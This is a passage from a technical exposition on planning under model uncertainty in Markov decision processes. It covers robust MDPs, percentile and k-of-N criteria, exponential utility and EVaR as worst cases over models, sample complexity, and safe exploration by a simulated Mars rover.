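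Errors also accumulate over a long plan. Suppose a rover has taken 1,000 careful steps without a fall. The observed frequency of falls is zero, so a 20-step crossing looks safe. But if the true chance of a fall is 0.3% per step, the rover would still complete 1,000 steps without a fall 5% of the time, and the crossing would fail in 5.8% of runs. Minmax doesn't protect against this error, because it considers only outcomes that are possible in the model.

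### The worst model in a set

A robust MDP replaces the single estimated model with a set of possible models, and the planner judges each policy by its expected return under the worst of them. Jay Satia and Roy Lave studied such problems in 1973, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui developed efficient methods for them in 2005. Let P(s, a) be the set of distributions over next states that she considers possible. The recursion is

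Vₜ(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′) ], with the minimum over every p in P(s, a)

The imaginary opponent now chooses the probabilities, and chance still decides the outcome. If P(s, a) contained every distribution over the possible next states, the opponent could make the worst state certain, and the recursion would become minmax.

Suppose the traveller thinks her chance of making the tight connection lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and her chance of a good result on standby between 0.4 and 0.6. Standby is worth at least 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 20 = 4, so she prefers the ticket, which is worth 5. The tight connection is then worth at least 20 + 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 5 = 63.5, compared with 60 for the loose one. She books the tight connection and buys a ticket if she misses it. She would switch to the loose connection if the lowest plausible chance of making the tight one were below about 0.64.

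The recursion assumes rectangularity, which means that the opponent's choice of distribution for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. Without this assumption, the worst distribution at one step could depend on choices elsewhere, and the planner could no longer work backwards one state at a time.

Assuming a rectangular set can make the planner too cautious. Suppose a flight takes 7 hours against the wind and 5 hours with it, and the wind blows the same way all day. A round trip then takes 12 hours of flying, whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set allows a headwind in both directions, so its worst case is 14 hours.

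The opponent may also change the probabilities each time the planner returns to the same state. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) shows that a single fixed model already achieves the worst case in infinite-horizon discounted problems, so changing the probabilities gives the opponent no advantage there.

Another criticism is that robust planning ignores how likely each model is. Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (2012), describe several attempts to make robust planning less pessimistic. One balances the return under the most plausible model against the worst case, and another limits how many of the probabilities can deviate from their estimates.

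### Percentiles over models

If the planner can say how likely each model is, she can use a percentile instead of the worst case. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study criteria of this kind. Write V(π, M) for the expected return of policy π under model M. She looks for the policy with the highest y such that

P( V(π, M) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − α

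where the probability is over models. This is the value at risk of an expected return, and it is a different quantity from the value at risk of the return itself. If plan A fails with a probability of exactly 0.1, only one model is possible, and every percentile over models is 80. The 5th percentile over outcomes is still −100.

Suppose the planner has only ten records of A, one of them a failure, and initially treated every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The 5th percentile of A's expected return is then about 27, so she prefers B's sure 50. With 100 records and ten failures, the 5th percentile rises to about 68 and she prefers A, although the extra records don't make her next run any safer.

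A planner with only one run may have a wrong model, bad luck or both. A percentile of expected returns addresses only the risk of a wrong model. To address both risks, the planner could apply exponential utility or CVaR to the return within each model, then take a low percentile over the models.

Delage and Mannor's criterion is NP-hard for general uncertainty about rewards or transitions, even with a small fixed horizon, as Chen and Bowling report. It is tractable when only the rewards are uncertain and they follow a normal distribution. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Its expected return is Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), which is then also normally distributed. At α = 5%, the planner maximises

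(mean of Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)) − 1.64 × (its standard deviation)

Standard convex optimisation can solve this problem, which depends only on the expected visits. The variance of a return over outcomes was much harder to handle because it depends on how rewards combine within a run.

Delage and Mannor's approximation for uncertain transitions works when the planner has enough observations of each state and action, and the uncertainty about each is independent of the others. Moldovan and Abbeel object that its safety guarantees are accurate only if the uncertainty is small.

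A robust MDP can also provide a lower bound on the percentile. If the set of models contains the true one with probability 95%, the policy's true expected return is at least the robust value with that probability. But the sets for all state-action pairs must contain their true models at the same time. With 100 pairs, the simplest way to ensure this is to make each set wide enough to contain its true model with probability 99.95%, which can make the bound very loose.

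### Averaging over the worse models

Chen and Bowling keep the distribution over models general and change the objective instead. In their k-of-N criterion, N models are drawn at random, an opponent picks the k on which the policy does worst, and one of those k is selected at random. The policy's score is its expected return in this game.

Suppose A's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, so its expected return is 90 or 50. The 1-of-1 score is the plain average, 70. The 1-of-2 score is 60, because the worse of two draws is 90 only a quarter of the time, and the 1-of-5 score is about 51. As N grows with k/N fixed, the score approaches CVaR over models at level k/N. Ruszczyński and Zhang also keep the worst of several draws in their mini-batches, but they draw next states rather than models.

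Chen and Bowling prove that a planner can efficiently approximate any objective whose weights over the percentiles never increase from worse models to better ones, as long as the weights change smoothly apart from a few jumps. Spectral risk measures require the same ordering. An objective based on a single percentile violates it, because it puts all the weight on that percentile and none on the lower ones.

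When transitions are uncertain, the planner can plan efficiently only over a fixed, short horizon. The best policy may depend on the whole history, because what has already happened is evidence about the model. With 9 states and 3 actions, she must plan for 6,813 possible histories over three steps and about 10²⁸ over twenty.

Chen and Bowling solve the game with a method developed for games such as poker. The method repeatedly draws N models, finds the k on which the current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better on one of them. They tested it on a simulated diabetic patient who chooses an insulin dose at three meals a day, and evaluated the policies on more than 10,000 sampled models. The policy that was optimal for the average model did worse than the 1-of-1 policy at almost every percentile. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst fifth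 of models, but gave up more in the good ones. The test is small and artificial, but it shows that replacing uncertain probabilities with their averages can produce a poor policy even for a risk-neutral planner.

### Exponential utility as a worst case over models

Risk aversion about outcomes and distrust of the model can lead to exactly the same choices. Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012), proves this for exponential utility. The result uses relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an alternative distribution q is from the planner's model p:

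KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) ln( q(x)/p(x) )

It is zero if the two are the same and infinite if q allows an outcome that p rules out. The equivalence is

CE(X at β) = min over q of { E_q[X] + (1/β) KL(q‖p) }

where E_q is the expectation under q. An opponent lowers the expected return by changing the probabilities, but has to pay for moving away from the model.

To derive it, define a distribution that gives each outcome a weight in proportion to its penalty:

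q\*(x) = p(x) exp(−βx)/Z, where Z = E[exp(−βX)]

For any q, the definition of relative entropy gives

KL(q‖q\*) = KL(q‖p) + β E_q[X] + ln Z

Dividing by β and rearranging,

E_q[X] + (1/β) KL(q‖p) = −(1/β) ln Z + (1/β) KL(q‖q\*)

The first term on the right is the certainty equivalent. The second is never negative and is zero when q = q\*, so the minimum is the certainty equivalent and q\* is the opponent's best choice.

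For plan A at β = 0.02, the opponent raises the probability of failure from 0.1 to about 0.86. This lowers the expected return to −72, and the penalty for the change adds 79, giving A's certainty equivalent of 7.5. With a larger β, the penalty for the same change is smaller, so the opponent can do more damage. Osogami's article prints the weight on relative entropy as β instead of 1/β, which would reverse the effect of β, but Zhang and colleagues give the correct weight.

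The result extends to a whole policy because the relative entropy between two distributions over complete runs is the expected sum of the relative entropies at each step. The opponent can therefore change the transition probabilities one step at a time and incur a penalty for each change as it occurs. Osogami shows that the best policy for exponential utility is also the best policy against this opponent.

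He proves a similar equivalence for nested CVaR. It gives the same policy as a robust MDP in which the opponent can multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α at every step. The caution of nested objectives accumulates because the opponent gets a new allowance at each step, whereas under static CVaR it gets one allowance for the whole run.

### EVaR as a limit on how wrong the model is

EVaR gives the opponent a fixed distance instead of a price:

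EVaR(X at δ) = min over q of { E_q[X] : KL(q‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ) }

To show this, we can penalize the opponent by 1/β for each unit of relative entropy beyond the limit. By the equivalence above, the lowest value the opponent can reach under that penalty is CE(X at β) − (1/β) ln(1/δ). Because the problem is convex, the maximum of this value over all β equals the constrained minimum, and EVaR is defined as that maximum.

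At δ = 0.05 the limit is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. Making plan A's failure certain requires a relative entropy of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3, which is within the limit, so A's EVaR is −100. Making plan C's loss certain would require ln(1/0.04) ≈ 3.2, which exceeds the limit. The opponent can only raise the probability of that loss to about 97%, so C's EVaR is −386.

This also makes sense of values of δ that are hard to interpret as a probability of failure. At δ = 0.9, the opponent can raise A's failure probability from 0.1 to about 0.26. A planner who estimated 0.1 from ten records may well want protection against an error of that size, because a true probability of 0.26 would produce at most one failure in ten runs about 22% of the time.

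Neither criterion protects against an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability, because giving it any probability would require infinite relative entropy. So the rover with a clean record of 1,000 steps still looks perfectly safe. The criteria also don't help if the model has the wrong rewards or leaves out a state.

EVaR's protection per step also shrinks as the plan gets longer, because the opponent has one allowance for the whole run. Suppose each step has a 0.1 chance of a setback and the opponent spreads its allowance evenly. At δ = 0.05, the opponent can raise this chance to about 0.30 at every step of a 20-step plan, but only to about 0.16 in a 200-step plan. With a fixed β, the opponent's penalty for a given change at one step does not depend on the plan's length.

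The amount of evidence does not affect how far the opponent can change the probabilities either. If two connections both have an estimated 10% chance of failure, one from 700 records and the other from seven, the same change to either estimate has the same relative entropy. Osogami notes that the penalty on the opponent's changes could vary between states, which would let the planner rely less on estimates from few records. But the criterion would then no longer be exponential utility of the total return.

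A planner who is already risk-averse about outcomes should not count that caution again as protection against a wrong model. If she chose β = 0.02 because of how she feels about losses, that β leaves her no extra margin for model error.

### How much data each criterion needs

The amount of data needed to learn a good policy depends heavily on the criterion. Researchers usually study this with a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state, and count the samples needed to get within ε of the best value with high probability. The table shows how this number grows, ignoring logarithmic factors, in discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1.

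| Objective | Growth in the number of samples |
|---|---|
| Expected return | \|S\|\|A\| / (ε²(1 − γ)³) |
| Recursive entropic risk, lower bound | \|S\|\|A\| exp(β/(1 − γ)) / (ε²β²) |
| Recursive entropic risk, upper bound | \|S\|\|A\| min{\|S\|, 1/(1 − γ)²} exp(2β/(1 − γ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²) |
| Recursive CVaR at level α, upper bound | \|S\|\|A\| / (ε²(1 − γ)⁶α²) |

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* contains both entropic bounds, which apply when the planner uses the same β at every step. The exponential factor in the lower bound grows with β/(1 − γ), which is β times the largest possible return. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the factor is 2.7. It rises to about 22,000 if β is ten times larger, or if γ is 0.99, which makes the effective horizon ten times longer.

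The exponential appears because very rare outcomes can dominate the average penalty. At β = 0.02, for example, plan C's loss of 400 would double the average penalty even if its probability were only 1 in 13,400. This would lower the certainty equivalent by about 35 points, but the planner would need about 13,400 records to expect to see the loss once.

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies a wider class of measures, again applied at every step. An optimised certainty equivalent is the maximum over z of z + E[u(X − z)]. This is the same form as the objectives of Moghimi and colleagues, but the utility u must be concave and non-decreasing. Mortensen and Talebi prove that a learner can guarantee a good policy from a finite number of samples if u is finite everywhere, and that no such guarantee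 is possible otherwise.

Minmax, with u(x) = 0 for x ≥ 0 and minus infinity for x < 0, has no such guarantee, because any finite set of samples may miss the worst outcome. Heger's learning rule has the same problem. CVaR is learnable, but the number of samples it needs grows as 1/α², so moving from the 5% level to the 1% level takes 25 times as many.

Low percentiles are hard to estimate even for a single known plan, because few records fall in the tail of the distribution. Among 1,000 records, only about ten lie in the worst 1%. For a normal distribution, estimating the 0.1th percentile takes about 20 times as many records as estimating the 5th percentile with the same accuracy.

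Plan C is a harder case. Its true probability of loss is 4%, but about a fifth of the time a sample of 100 records will contain more than five losses, and the estimated 5th percentile is then −400 instead of 75. Reducing the chance of this error to 1% takes roughly 2,000 records. No realistic number of trials could confirm a risk level as small as the 10⁻⁸ in Moldovan and Abbeel's grid world, so a guarantee at that level depends entirely on the model.

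A planner who cannot practise may have only a fixed set of past records. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) study this case in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward of each state and action, and the penalty is larger where the data are thin. They find that here too, the number of records needed must depend exponentially on β/(1 − γ). It also grows as the best policy's actions become rarer in the data, so a traveller needs more records if the best route is a safe one that few people took.

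### Exploring only where return is possible

A planner may also be able to improve her model during the run, if she can do so without ending it. Standard exploration methods favour states that the learner has rarely visited, and assume that it can always get back from them. Moldovan and Abbeel instead require the policy to keep a return possible with at least a chosen probability. A policy is safe at level 0.98, for example, if the learner could still return to its starting point with probability at least 0.98 whenever someone recalled it. The probability covers both chance and uncertainty about the model.

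Averaging the possible models can make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose a rover's only way home is over a ridge that it can either always climb or never climb, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5, so ten attempts would bring the rover home with probability 99.9%. In reality, its chance of getting home is only 50%, because repeating a failed attempt does not help.

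Moldovan and Abbeel also require a single return policy that works with high enough probability across all the models together. Having a way back under each model is not enough, because a rover that does not know whether the way home is left or right may take the wrong one.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they use a lower bound on the probability of return. They plan in the average model but subtract a penalty wherever the transition probabilities are uncertain:

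σ(s, a) = Σₛ′ E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ]

Here P is the unknown probability, p is its average, and the expectation is over models. For the ridge, σ is −0.25 for success and −0.25 for failure, or −0.5 in total. The bound v on the probability of return solves v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v, so v = 0, although the true probability is 0.5. The bound is safe, but it puts the probability of failure at 1, twice the true value. Moldovan and Abbeel also found that the penalty was twice as large as necessary in their grid experiments.

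The algorithm first finds the best return policy with this penalty. It then finds the most informative exploration policy that satisfies the safety constraint, takes one action, updates its beliefs about the terrain and plans again.

They tested it in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with height data from an orbiting camera. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. It could also measure the height of nearby terrain, and so learn about a slope before driving onto it. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy, in 15,000 steps.

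| Exploration method | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 constraint only to the average model did just as badly. These results cover one area of simulated terrain, but they show that caution can increase what an explorer learns when mistakes are permanent. The rover learned most at level 0.70, but that level allows a 30% chance of being unable to return, which is a large risk for an irreplaceable vehicle.

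*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires a way back, and adds a guarantee that every state on the explorer's path stays above a safety threshold with high probability. Both methods depend on the explorer's initial beliefs. If those beliefs rule out a hazard, such as soft sand on a gentle slope, the explorer can drive into it while satisfying every constraint.
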